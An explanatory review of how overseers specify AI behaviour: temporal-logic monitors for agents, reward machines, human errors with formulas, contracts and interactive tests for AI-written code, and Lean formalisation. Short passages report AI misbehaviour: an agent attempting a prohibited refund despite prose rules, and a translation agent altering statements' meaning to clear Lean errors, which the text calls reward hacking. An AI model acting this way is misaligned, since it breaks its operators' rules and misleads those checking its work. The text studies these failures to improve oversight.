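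Monitoring suits language models because nobody can yet prove in advance how a whole system containing one will behave. *SoK* describes TemporalGuard, which monitors conversations in this way. It first has to turn each message into basic statements, and this step is less exact than the logic. Someone or something must decide, for example, whether "see a doctor if it gets worse" counts as a warning. If a judge model decides, it can make the same mistakes as when it marks a rubric.

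The problem is smaller when the steps are commands to software, since a program can read those exactly. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes AGENT-C, a system for customer service agents that look up orders and issue refunds. A developer writes rules in a small language with words such as "before", "after" and "exists". One rule requires the agent to identify the customer and confirm that the order is theirs before opening it. Whenever the language model proposes a command, a solver checks whether adding it to the commands so far would break a rule. If so, the model has to generate a different command.

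The researchers tested AGENT-C on retail and airline tasks. *Conformance* measures how well the agent follows the rules, and *utility* is the share of tasks it completes while following them.

| Model | Conformance alone | Conformance with AGENT-C | Utility alone | Utility with AGENT-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

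The design almost guarantees perfect conformance, since the system blocks every command that breaks a rule. The gain in utility is more informative, because blocking could easily have kept the agent from finishing its work. Prose instructions alone did not stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from attempting a prohibited refund to a different account when a customer demanded one.

None of these figures measures whether the rules match the policy. The shop's written policy lets agents identify a customer by email, or by name and postcode, but the formula that Kamath and colleagues use to illustrate it accepts only the email lookup. An agent following that formula alone would pass verification while turning away customers who gave a name and postcode instead.

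### Reward machines

An automaton can also supply the reward for training. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) attaches a reward to each move between an automaton's states. In its main example, a robot has to fetch coffee and take it to an office without stepping on any decorations. The automaton has one state for "no coffee yet" and another for "has coffee". Reaching the office earns a reward of 1 only in the second state, and stepping on a decoration ends the task with no reward.

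The reward for entering the office therefore depends on the past. Training makes it Markov again by treating the robot's position and the machine's state as one larger state. Training can also be faster because the agent has access to the machine's structure, so it can use one step of experience to work out what the same step would have earned in each of the machine's other states.

A reward machine with three states (no warning yet, one warning, more than one) can express the wish for exactly one warning, which no Markov reward could express in the two-paragraph example. But no reward machine can base a reward on how many times an agent has visited a place, because the count has no upper limit and the machine has a fixed number of states.

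The medical overseer could turn the emergency automaton into a reward machine by subtracting 20 if advice comes before the warning and 1,000 if the answer ends without a warning. The machine needs an extra state to distinguish a late warning from a missing one. These penalties restore the difference in seriousness that was missing from the formula, but the overseer again has to choose the numbers.

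### Rules without a deadline

"Eventually" and "always" set no time limit, which makes it impossible to guarantee that an agent has learned to satisfy them. Suppose a robot must eventually reach its charger. It faces two stiff doors, one leading to the charger and the other to a stairwell from which it can't return. Each attempt to open a door succeeds with a small probability p. The best policy is to keep pushing the door to the charger, which is certain to open eventually. During training the robot can start again any number of times, but until a door opens, it can only guess which one leads to the charger.

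This is a version of an example from Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*. They proved that to learn a nearly optimal policy with probability at least 1 − δ, whichever door is the right one, the robot needs at least this many attempts:

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For a 90% chance of success, δ is 0.1. The robot then needs about 160 attempts if p is 1 in 100, about 1,600 if it is 1 in 1,000, and 1.6 million if it is 1 in a million. Since the robot doesn't know p, no number of attempts is enough for a guarantee. "Never enter the stairwell" has the same problem.

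The theorem covers every LTL formula. A guarantee from a finite number of attempts, valid in all environments, is possible only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the formula is true. "Reach the charger within 100 steps" meets this condition. If p is so small that no door opens in training, even the right door would hardly ever open within 100 steps, so choosing the wrong one barely lowers the chance of reaching the charger in time.

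As the theory predicts, the number of samples existing algorithms needed in experiments rose steeply when p fell from 0.1 to 0.001. Yang and colleagues list several ways around this limit. The overseer can set a deadline or supply a minimum value for p. The algorithm can also report the best guarantee it has reached, which may be worthless, or pursue a relaxed version of the formula. The theorem doesn't prevent agents from learning such rules in practice. It also doesn't affect the medical assistant if conversations have a maximum length, because both of the assistant's formulas then have a deadline.

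### Mistakes in writing formulas

All of this assumes that the overseer can write the right formula. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began to study whether people can do this after two of them attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker's introduction to LTL contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed, although the audience knew some LTL. In their study, *Little Tricky Logic*, students and researchers translated short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues later tested other groups, including people at a research symposium on temporal logic, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*. The first three rows of the table come from the earlier study.

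| Group | Wrong descriptions of formulas | Wrong formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students of applied logic | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who knew some LTL | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students from a later class | 24% | 47% |
| Symposium participants | 20% | 34% |
| Students of autonomous agents, 2023 | 16% | 21% |
| Students of autonomous agents, 2024 | 16% | 25% |
| Beginners, before a lecture on LTL | 48% | 66% |
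| The same class, after the lecture | 39% | 63% |

The groups answered different sets of questions, so small differences between rows mean little. The error rates may also be higher than in everyday work, because the researchers picked questions that had already exposed misunderstandings. But the sentences were short, and every group made more mistakes writing formulas than reading them.

The most common mistake in the earlier study was to leave out an "always". For the medical assistant, this would give

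sign → (no advice until warning)

which applies only to the first step of the conversation. If the user mentions arm pain in a third message, the formula places no restriction on the answer. About half of the 57 students also misread "until" as weak until, so they would have thought that an empty answer satisfied the emergency clause. Others thought that the first statement must become false when the second becomes true. On that reading, the sentence with the warning would also have to contain other advice, so an answer that opened with the warning alone would break the rule.

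Practice may help people learn temporal logic. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025), in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*, built an online tutor in which each wrong option matches a known misunderstanding. Its roughly 254 users answered 2,261 questions and got 23% wrong, and a missing "always" was again the most common cause. These figures don't show whether the tutor reduces errors. Bisping, Loch and colleagues (2026), in *Tempus fugit*, present a browser game in which a player's spells work only when a formula is true of the trace the player has built so far. They intend it as an introduction to the subject, and it teaches people to read formulas but not to write them.

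### Checking a finished specification

Since reading is easier than writing, it is natural to have a machine write the formula and a person approve it. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people can do the approving. Their 62 participants included members of the public and people from research groups in formal methods, the field that uses logic to check systems.

Each participant judged 30 specifications for a team playing capture the flag on a grid. For each one, they chose whether it was valid, meaning that every plan that satisfied it would win the game, whether some plan that satisfied it would lose, or whether no plan could satisfy it. Participants earned a bonus for each correct answer.

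Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among the three answers would score 33%. But half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

Participants usually judged specifications to be valid, even those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. In a safety check, wrongly approving a specification is worse than wrongly rejecting one, because the approved specification permits the failure. Siu and colleagues also reanalysed the data from *Little Tricky Logic* and found signs of the same bias, although people there did better overall. That task was easier because people only had to check a formula against a single trace.

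Participants were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to make confidence a useful guide to correctness. The 13 who knew formal methods well tended to score higher, but they were very confident whether they were right or wrong.

The researchers also varied the format, showing some specifications as raw formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. Participants preferred the text, but the format had no significant effect on accuracy. Neither did the length or depth of the specification, though all the specifications were fairly simple. With 62 participants, the study could have missed a modest effect. It is still strong evidence against the idea that unfamiliar symbols are the main obstacle, because the English text had no such symbols and did not significantly improve accuracy.

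Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal logic specifications as interpretable, but none had tested this on anyone except its own authors. The experiment Siu and colleagues ran is limited evidence about professional reviewers, because the task was new to every participant and they lost only a small bonus if they approved a bad specification.

### Sentence templates

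Restricted English is a compromise between prose and symbols. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) has engineers write requirements as sentences with fixed slots for when the rule applies, what triggers it, which component it concerns, how soon the component must respond and what the response is. The medical overseer might write:

Whenever sign the assistant shall at the next timepoint satisfy warning.

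The tool turns the sentence into temporal logic. The engineer chooses the timing from a list of phrases, and the tool adds the outer "always" that people often forget. Templates should therefore prevent some of the errors that Greenman and colleagues found, although the engineer can still choose the wrong phrase.

Readers can miss a detail even in a well-chosen sentence. The tutor by Prasad and colleagues uses patterns in reverse, to turn formulas into English questions.

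| Formula | English pattern |
|---|---|
| always (a → eventually b) | Whenever a holds, eventually b will hold |
| always eventually a | There will always be a point in the future where a holds |
| always (a → next (b until c)) | Whenever a happens, b will hold until c holds |

The formula in the last row requires b from one step after a, but the sentence could also mean that b must hold from the same moment as a. A reader who approves the sentence hasn't necessarily approved the one-step delay. Formulas outside the patterns translate into less readable sentences, and a fixed set of templates reads well because it excludes them. For example, the tutor translates one such formula as "Eventually, globally, z holds is necessary for n holds", which its designers acknowledge is confusing.

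Templates may not help much with checking, since Siu and colleagues found that English text did no better than symbols. But their text rendered each formula symbol by symbol, and sentences designed for readers might do better.

Language models could remove the need for templates by translating ordinary prose into logic, but the user still has to check the result. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) proposes two aids for people who don't know the logic: a short explanation that links each part of the requirement to part of the formula, and a timeline that depicts the formula. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) adds a round of human feedback on the model's formula before anyone uses it. Both approaches depend on people noticing when a formula is wrong, and Siu and colleagues' participants were bad at this.

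### Judging examples instead of formulas

Siu and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, showing people examples of the behaviour that a specification allows. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, go further and don't ask the user to read formulas at all. Their program starts with every formula up to a certain size that fits a few labelled traces. It picks two of the remaining formulas, finds a trace that satisfies one but not the other, and asks the user whether that behaviour is acceptable. Each answer eliminates every formula that contradicts it.

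In their example, a robot must deliver each object before it picks up another. At one point the program's best guess is that every pickup is eventually followed by a delivery. It shows the user a trace with two pickups and then one delivery. The user rejects the trace, which rules out that guess, and the program's new guess is the correct formula. The user can also give hints in ordinary language, such as that a delivery should follow a pickup. The program needed 16 labels with this hint and 20 without it.

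The medical overseer could settle the open questions about the emergency clause in the same way, without anyone having to know the logical distinctions behind them. The overseer would judge whether an empty answer is acceptable, which would settle the choice between "until" and weak until, and then judge "Try an antacid, but this could be a heart attack", which would settle whether the warning needs its own sentence.

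Roy and Huang tested the program on 36 target formulas, with up to 5.1 million candidates. When it compared all the remaining candidates, it found every target. After ten initial traces, it needed 6.2 more labels on average, or 2.5 when it used only traces that could occur in a particular environment. Correct hints cut the number of labels by up to 16%.

A simulated teacher that knew the target formula gave all of these labels, so the experiments measure how many questions the method needs but not how well people answer them. People can probably judge whether a robot's behaviour is acceptable more easily than they can validate a formula. But the program permanently discards any formula that conflicts with a label, so a single mistaken answer could eliminate the formula the user wanted.

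## Typed specifications and contracts for AI-written programs

Temporal logic describes the order of events. Someone who asks an AI to write a program usually wants to state something simpler, namely what the program should return for each input. Programmers have several formats for stating this, and a machine can check code against each of them.

### Types and contracts

A *type* is a kind of data, such as a whole number, a date or a piece of text. A type checker analyzes a program before it runs and rejects it if, for example, the code multiplies a date by a piece of text. Programmers can build new types from existing ones.

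A *contract* usually specifies more than a type does. Its *precondition* is what must be true of the input, and its *postcondition* is what must then be true of the output. A square root program might have the precondition that the input isn't negative, and the postcondition that the output multiplied by itself gives the input. If someone enters −4, the program can return anything without breaking the contract. A careless precondition can make a contract worthless, because every program satisfies a contract whose precondition no input meets.

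Lahiri arranges formal specifications by how much of the intended behaviour they cover.

| Format | What the overseer states | How a machine uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Test | The right output for one input | Runs the program on that input |
| Code contract | A condition on every output | Checks the condition each time the program runs |
| Logical contract | A condition that may involve "for all" and "there exists" | Proves before the program runs that it holds for every input |
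| Domain-specific language | A complete description, in a language made for one kind of task | Generates the program from the description |

A test covers only the inputs someone thought of, while a code contract checks every input that comes up but catches a mistake only as it happens. 3DGen is an example of the last row. It translates the prose standards for network data into a specialised language, then generates code that reads the data, and it has produced verified code for 20 standard formats.

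### A dose that must have a source

The medical overseer could define these types:

- A Source is an entry in the hospital's approved list of references.
- A Dose is an amount and a Source.
- Advice is a piece of text or a Dose.
- An UrgentAnswer is a Warning followed by a list of Advice.
- An OrdinaryAnswer is a list of Advice.

The type checker will reject any program that tries to make a Dose from an amount alone. These types prevent the program from creating an unsourced dose, whereas the temporal formula needed a monitor to catch one after the assistant had written it. The types also require an UrgentAnswer to begin with a warning.

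The weak point is the text, where the assistant could still write "take 20 mg" and the type checker would accept it. The overseer could add a check for numbers followed by units, but it would miss "two tablets". Allowing only fixed phrases would prevent this, but the assistant could then say very little.

The types also don't establish that a source supports the dose or that a question is urgent. A person or model has to choose between an UrgentAnswer and an OrdinaryAnswer before the rule about warnings has any effect. Brevity again needs an exact limit, and the fourth wish has to be left out because a type checker can only accept or reject.

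### Two ways to remove duplicates

Lahiri's main example is a request to remove duplicates from a list of whole numbers. The request has two reasonable readings, which give different results for [1, 2, 3, 2, 4].

| Reading | Output |
|---|---|
| Keep one copy of each number | [1, 2, 3, 4] |
| Remove every number that occurs more than once | [1, 3, 4] |

Language models typically write code for the first reading. A user who meant the second gets a program that runs, looks sensible and does the wrong thing. A postcondition with two clauses separates the readings:

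- Every number in the output occurs exactly once in the input.
- Every number that occurs exactly once in the input is in the output.

The first clause rules out [1, 2, 3, 4], because 2 occurs twice in the input. The second rules out an empty list, which the first clause alone would allow.

This postcondition still accepts [1, 1, 3, 4], so a program for removing duplicates could satisfy it while adding new duplicates. A third clause could forbid repeats in the output. The postcondition also accepts [4, 3, 1], and only the user knows whether the order matters.

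### Soundness and completeness

A specification is *sound* if it accepts every correct result, and *complete* if it rejects every incorrect one. The "common elements" specification required every element of the result to be in both lists and forbade repeats. It was sound but incomplete because it accepted an empty list even when the two lists shared elements.

Lahiri describes a way to measure both properties before anyone writes the program, using inputs with known correct outputs. The specification is sound on these examples if it accepts them all. Completeness is the share of wrong outputs it rejects when they replace the correct ones. For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the check might look like this:

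| Output | Original specification | With "if and only if" |
|---|---|---|
| [2, 3] (correct) | Accepts | Accepts |
| [2, 3, 4] | Rejects | Rejects |
| [2, 2, 3] | Rejects | Rejects |
| [2] | Accepts | Rejects |
| Empty list | Accepts | Rejects |

The original specification rejects two of the four wrong outputs, so its completeness is 50%, and the corrected one scores 100%. The score depends on which wrong outputs the tester tries. The original would also have scored 100% if the tester had tried only the two it rejects.

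Soundness depends on what the user wants. Both versions forbid repeats, so they are unsound for a user who expects the common elements of [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] to be [2, 2].

Across a whole set of specifications, this method found five faulty ones that the people labelling them had missed. Experts had labelled three wrongly, and copying errors had made the other two inconsistent. An incomplete specification can still be useful. Postconditions written by language models caught one in eight bugs in a collection of hundreds of real bugs from large Java projects.

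### Letting the machine choose the question

The user who supplies the correct outputs may not know which examples matter. TiCoder, a system first described in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), chooses the examples itself. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, explain how it works:

1. The user describes a function in prose.
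2. A language model writes a set of candidate programs and a set of tests, each with an input and a proposed output.
3. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate.
4. It shows the user the test that divides the candidates most evenly into those that pass and those that fail.
5. The user answers yes, no or undefined, where "undefined" means that the input breaks a precondition.
6. TiCoder discards the candidates that contradict a yes or no, and chooses another test.

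It scores each test by counting the candidates that pass and the candidates that fail, then dividing the smaller number by the larger. With eight candidates, a test that splits them four and four scores 1, and either answer eliminates half of them. A test that seven pass and one fails scores 1/7, and will probably eliminate only one. A test that all eight pass scores 0, because the answer wouldn't help choose between them.

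In one example, the user wants a function that recognises lowercase sequences joined by an underscore. TiCoder prompts the user to say whether "aa_bb_cc" should match. The user says no because they had only two sequences in mind, though they might never have thought to mention this in the request.

A yes-or-no answer conveys little information, but seven are enough to single out one program from 100 if each question splits the remaining candidates as evenly as possible. The user doesn't have to foresee the ambiguities in their request, because disagreements between the candidates reveal them. An RLHF labeller's answers are just as limited, but they usually compare whichever two outputs the chatbot happened to produce, and as a result many of them reveal little about what the labeller prefers.

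The method can't find a mistake that all the candidates share. Fakhoury and colleagues simulated a perfect user on short Python problems and used GPT-4 to generate 100 candidates for each. TiCoder's first choice was correct for 81.6% of problems after one question, compared with 67.1% for a program taken directly from the model. Four more questions raised this only to 83.7%. For about 13% of the problems, none of the 100 candidates was correct, so no number of questions would have helped.

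A user study also tested TiCoder with 15 people. Lahiri calls them professional developers, but the original paper lists six from industry and nine from academia. Each person did three tasks, using a different assistant for each. In each task, they saw up to five AI-written programs, at most one of them correct, and had to pick the correct one or say there was none.

| Assistant | Correct answers | Average time | Reported mental load (out of 100) |
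|---|---|---|---|
| Showed the programs only | 40% | 328 seconds | 45 |
| First asked whether two proposed outputs were right | 84% | 284 seconds | 28 |
| First asked the user to type the two outputs | 64% | 254 seconds | 30 |

The rise from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, but the rise to 64% and the differences in time were not.

One question suggests why judging a proposed output may be easier than supplying one. The task was to find the smallest number missing from the list [1, 2, 4, 6], counting from 0. Everyone who saw the proposed answer, 0, correctly accepted it, but half of those who had to type the answer themselves typed 3. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have accepted 3 if the assistant had proposed it. In another task, though, both proposed outputs were wrong, and everyone rejected the one that the paper describes.

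The study probably overstates the benefit of the questions themselves. The researchers picked tests that would eliminate one or two of the five programs, so people who answered correctly also had fewer programs left to check. The size of the effect is also uncertain because the study had only 15 participants. As with Roy and Huang's program, one wrong answer is enough to discard every correct candidate.

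### Confirming a readable query

A few tests leave most inputs unchecked. In *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025) propose that the user confirm a general statement instead. Their system, Astrogator, is for Ansible, a language for managing many remote computers from a central one.

In the full design, a language model would turn the user's request into a *formal query*, a sentence in restricted English with an exact meaning. The user would confirm or correct the query. A language model would then write the program, and a verifier would work out what the program does to the computers and compare this with the query. Finally, the user would review any assumptions the program makes that the query doesn't mention.

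When asked to copy a file from one location to another, all six language models the researchers tried copied it from the controller, although the researchers meant that both locations were on the remote computer. The formal query has to name the computer for each location, as in "from remote" and "to remote", so the user can see which reading the system has chosen.

The query language also leaves out details that users may not know. A user can ask to install "numpy", a package for numerical work, and Astrogator looks up its exact name on each operating system in a table the researchers compiled.

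To test the verifier, the six models each wrote ten programs for each of 21 tasks. Of these 1,260 programs, 334 were correct.

| | Verifier accepted | Verifier rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 277 (83%) | 57 (17%) |
| Incorrect programs | 70 (8%) | 856 (92%) |

About 80% of the accepted programs were correct, compared with 27% of all the programs.

Of the 70 incorrect programs that the verifier accepted, 49 were for the task of copying a file on the remote computer. They copied it from the controller instead, which was the mistake that the query's wording was meant to prevent. The verifier accepted them because the result would be right if the controller happened to have a file with the same contents. Astrogator lists this assumption for the user to check, but the evaluation had no users. Without this task, 93% of the accepted programs were correct.

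Seven other incorrect programs did more than the query required. For example, one query asked for a file to be created if it didn't exist, and some programs overwrote the file when it did. A person would take the request to mean that an existing file should stay unchanged. The verifier allows extra actions because a good program sometimes needs them, such as installing a missing tool.

Most of the 57 correct programs that the verifier rejected used a valid alternative missing from the researchers' table, such as a second location for the same program.

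The researchers wrote all the queries by hand, so these figures measure verification but not validation. Siu and colleagues' participants often approved temporal logic specifications that allowed failure, even when they read them in English. Astrogator's queries are much simpler, but nobody has shown that users would notice a wrong one.

### When checking proofs is cheap

In mathematics, verification is now so fast that most of the remaining difficulty is in writing the specification. Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write proofs that a computer can check. A theorem's statement is a type, and a proof is a value of that type, so checking a proof is a form of type checking.

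AI agents have found bugs in Lean's proof checkers, which prompted work on more secure ones. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a checker that Claude wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision. It can check all of Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, in about 100 seconds. According to *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), mathematicians used the checker in November 2026 to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

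A checker establishes that a proof supports the formal statement, but not that the statement says what its author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, illustrates this with a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem:

For all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This kind of mistake is fairly safe, since a correct checker will never accept a proof of a false statement. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous.

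*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) shows how small changes can cause either kind of mistake. Its example is the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set (for real numbers, a closed and bounded one) attains its maximum. The formal statement must assume that the set isn't empty and conclude that it contains a point x such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every point y in the set. Leaving out the assumption makes the theorem false. If the order is reversed, so that for every y there is an x with f(y) ≤ f(x), the theorem is trivially true of any function, because x can be y itself. In a pilot study with graduate-level statements, 19% of the formal versions from a leading AI translator changed the meaning in some way.

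A Lean proof may also cover less than readers assume. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Xena counts 290 theorems with code, and in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only one of the paper's corollaries, so Lean hasn't checked the main result. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main result.

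Just reading the formal statement can be a large job. The AI company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof runs to thousands of pages. The statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate definitions, and considers the proof's existence the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

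Experts make mistakes in formal statements too. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues spent ten months writing Lean statements of the main results of 50 recent papers for *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026). They reviewed every statement by hand and then checked them with AI models, which found mistakes in 11 of the 50. In another seven cases, the published theorem itself lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. The corrected statements went online in August 2026, and by early October AI-based systems had supplied accepted proofs of 40 of them.

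### Can AI write the formal statement?

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI systems translate textbook mathematics into Lean. They counted a translation as faithful if Lean accepted it as well formed and two judge models agreed that it kept the original meaning. An agent based on GPT-5.2 produced well-formed Lean for 87.2% of 227 statements, but only 57.7% counted as faithful. Human reviewers confirmed that most of the gap between these figures was due to real errors.

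Error messages from Lean helped the agent produce many more well-formed statements, but nearly half of the additional ones failed the test for correct meaning. This is a mild form of reward hacking, since the agent could clear an error by changing the statement's meaning.

Newer models are much better at this. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each had a single attempt and no tools, and one of the same judges accepted each model's translations for 83% of the statements. The judge rejected 54 of their well-formed translations, but other models reviewed these more closely and found errors in only four. For textbook mathematics, the judge now seems to make more mistakes than the translators.

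People can also disagree about what a formal statement means. One translation stated that a function is injective, meaning it never gives the same output for two different inputs. The function also had to preserve multiplication, but the translation omitted this because the function's type already guaranteed it. Two of three human reviewers rejected the translation, and the third accepted it. A reader of the medical overseer's specification could have the same trouble, because a rule that mentions a Dose requires a source even if the word "source" doesn't appear in the rule.

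### The Navier–Stokes problem

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a million-dollar prize. The problem is whether the standard equations for fluid flow can "blow up", meaning they predict infinite speed at some point. OpenAI proved that they can, and published proofs in prose and in Lean.

*How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) says that the Lean proof leaves little doubt about the result, although most of the prose is incomprehensible. But *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the Lean proof and the prose proof don't correspond, so the Lean check doesn't validate the argument in the prose.

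Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve, so no translator can always be right. But Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that ordinary textbook statements are much easier than the worst case.

Even the official prose version of the Navier-Stokes problem allowed a result that many experts didn't want, so a more faithful translation into Lean would not have helped. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reports that the wording from 2000 includes an option in which an outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's proof uses this option, with a contrived force unlike anything in nature. Most experts had been thinking of a fluid with no outside force, and three mathematicians have since proved that OpenAI's method can't work without one.

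## What free language adds and what it costs

In ordinary prose, the medical overseer can state all four wishes directly. The overseer can write "a missed emergency is far worse than a long answer" without specifying how many long answers would be as bad as one missed emergency, and "no dose without a source" without defining a dose. The overseer can also give reasons, allow exceptions and mention situations that haven't come up yet. But prose, unlike a click or a formula, doesn't come with a fixed rule for turning it into a training signal or a test, so another system has to work out what the overseer meant and how far to apply it.

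### Instructions and descriptions

Some kinds of sentence are more useful to an AI than others. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) studied this in *How to talk so AI will learn*, using a mushroom-picking task. Each mushroom's value is the sum of one number for its colour and one for its texture.

| Colour | Value | Texture | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | +2 | Spotted | +1 |
| Red | 0 | Solid | 0 |
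| Blue | −2 | Striped | −1 |

A guide knows these values and a listener doesn't. At a patch with three mushrooms, the guide says one thing and the listener picks a mushroom. The listener may then visit more patches, which the guide can't see, with only that advice.

The guide can give either an *instruction*, which names a mushroom to take, or a *description*, which states the value of one feature, such as "blue is worth −2". A listener who follows an instruction literally takes the named mushroom whenever it is there and otherwise picks at random. After a description, the listener favours whichever mushrooms look best on that information.

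The total number of patches, H, measures how much the listener acts alone. The value of a statement is

(1/H) × average reward in this patch + (1 − 1/H) × average reward in a future patch

Suppose the first patch has a spotted red mushroom (worth 1), a solid blue one (−2) and a striped blue one (−3). With a literal listener, three possible statements have these results.

| Statement | This patch | Future patch | H = 1 | H = 4 | H = 10 |
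|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| "Blue is worth −2" | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| "Green is worth +2" | −1.33 | 1.28 | −1.33 | 0.62 | 1.02 |

The instruction is best if there is only one choice to make and the guide is supervising it. It helps little in later patches, because only one patch in three has a spotted red mushroom. The fact about green is useless in the first patch, which has nothing green in it, but it is the best thing to say to someone who will visit ten patches.

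Simulations over all 84 possible patches showed the same pattern. Instructions reached the highest possible average reward when H was 1, and descriptions did better as H grew. Under close supervision, instructions had a larger advantage when patches held more mushrooms, because a single feature then often fails to identify the best one.

The medical assistant is closer to the listener who goes on alone, because it will answer questions the overseer never sees. The description "A missed emergency is far worse than a long answer" applies to thousands of those questions, while the instruction "Open this answer with a warning about a heart attack" fixes only one answer. Comparisons and ratings also concern particular answers, so a reward model has to generalise from them, whereas a description states the general preference in a few words.

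### What people chose to say

Sumers and colleagues then had people play the guide. They recruited 119 people online, and the 99 who passed the comprehension and attention checks each advised 28 tourists. Each tourist's itinerary had one, two or four patches. The guides chose from menus of nine instructions and 16 descriptions, and never found out how well their advice worked.

Of the participants' 2,772 statements, 1,203 were instructions and 1,569 were descriptions. Participants mostly gave instructions to tourists with one patch and descriptions to the others. The shift from instructions to descriptions was large between one patch and two, but only just significant between two and four (p = 0.04). A breakdown by participant shows that 93 of the 99 used both kinds, though the main text gives 96.

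Since the menus allowed only 25 statements, the experiment compares two restricted languages. It is good evidence that an instruction-only format would prevent people from saying what they think is most useful to an independent agent, but weaker evidence about free prose. The guides had also learned the exact value of every feature and passed a quiz on them, whereas an overseer may never have assigned a numerical value to a missed emergency.

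### Inferring more than the words

If Alice says that she ate some of the cookies, Bob concludes that she didn't eat them all, because otherwise she would have said so. Linguists call this *pragmatic inference*. The Rational Speech Acts framework, a model from cognitive science, breaks it into three steps. A literal listener knows only what the words mean. A speaker picks the statement that would work best on a literal listener, with occasional lapses. A pragmatic listener knows how the speaker chooses and reasons backwards with Bayes' rule:

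P(values | statement) ∝ P(speaker picks this statement | values) × P(values)

The speaker follows Jeon and colleagues' model of roughly sensible choice, with a sentence as the chosen option.

When the guide points to the spotted red mushroom and the other two are blue, a pragmatic listener infers that spots are probably good or blue is probably bad. It can use this inference in a later patch with no spotted red mushroom, where a literal listener would have to guess. How far to generalise depends on which patches the guide had in mind, and the listener can estimate this too. An instruction suggests that the guide was thinking only of the patch in view, while a description suggests that the guide was also thinking of later ones.

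Sumers and colleagues gave the participants' statements to several simulated listeners. They also let each listener keep learning from the mushrooms it picked, and measured its regret (the total shortfall from the best possible choices) over 25 picks.

| Listener | Average reward in a future patch | Regret after 25 picks |
|---|---|---|
| Gets no advice | – | 12.14 |
| Takes the words literally | 0.79 | 10.23 |
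| Assumes one patch | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Assumes four patches | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Knows the number of patches | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Infers the number of patches | 0.94 | 9.55 |

A listener that assumed a fixed, often wrong trip length did worse than one that inferred the length, but better than one that took the words literally. Even the listener that was given the true length fell slightly behind on future reward, which suggests that people didn't choose their words quite as the theory predicts.

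A wrong model of the speaker did harm in one case that the averages don't show. Reading beyond the words raised the average reward by 0.42 when the statement was an instruction but lowered it by 0.07 when it was a description. The theory assumes that a guide says whatever leads to the best choices, true or not, so a guide would sometimes say that spots worth +1 are worth +2. The participants almost never exaggerated like this, but a pragmatic listener that heard the true value of +1 still treated +2 as quite likely.

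The same habit could help or hurt the medical overseer. An assistant that reads "answers should be short" pragmatically won't return an empty answer, because it understands that the overseer wants a reply. The reward function needed an extra term to rule out empty answers. But the assistant might also decide that "no dose without a source" wasn't meant to apply to a common painkiller, even though the overseer may have intended it to.

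### Written feedback compared with scores

People also use prose to criticise what an AI has already done. *Bridging the Gap*, a 2023 survey of feedback for language systems by Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, gives the example of a summary that leaves out half of its source's point. The comment "Misses the ethical concerns" shows what is wrong with the summary, which a score of 0.7 doesn't. But criticism is harder to train on, because a learning algorithm can raise a score directly, while someone has to find a way to turn a criticism into an update.

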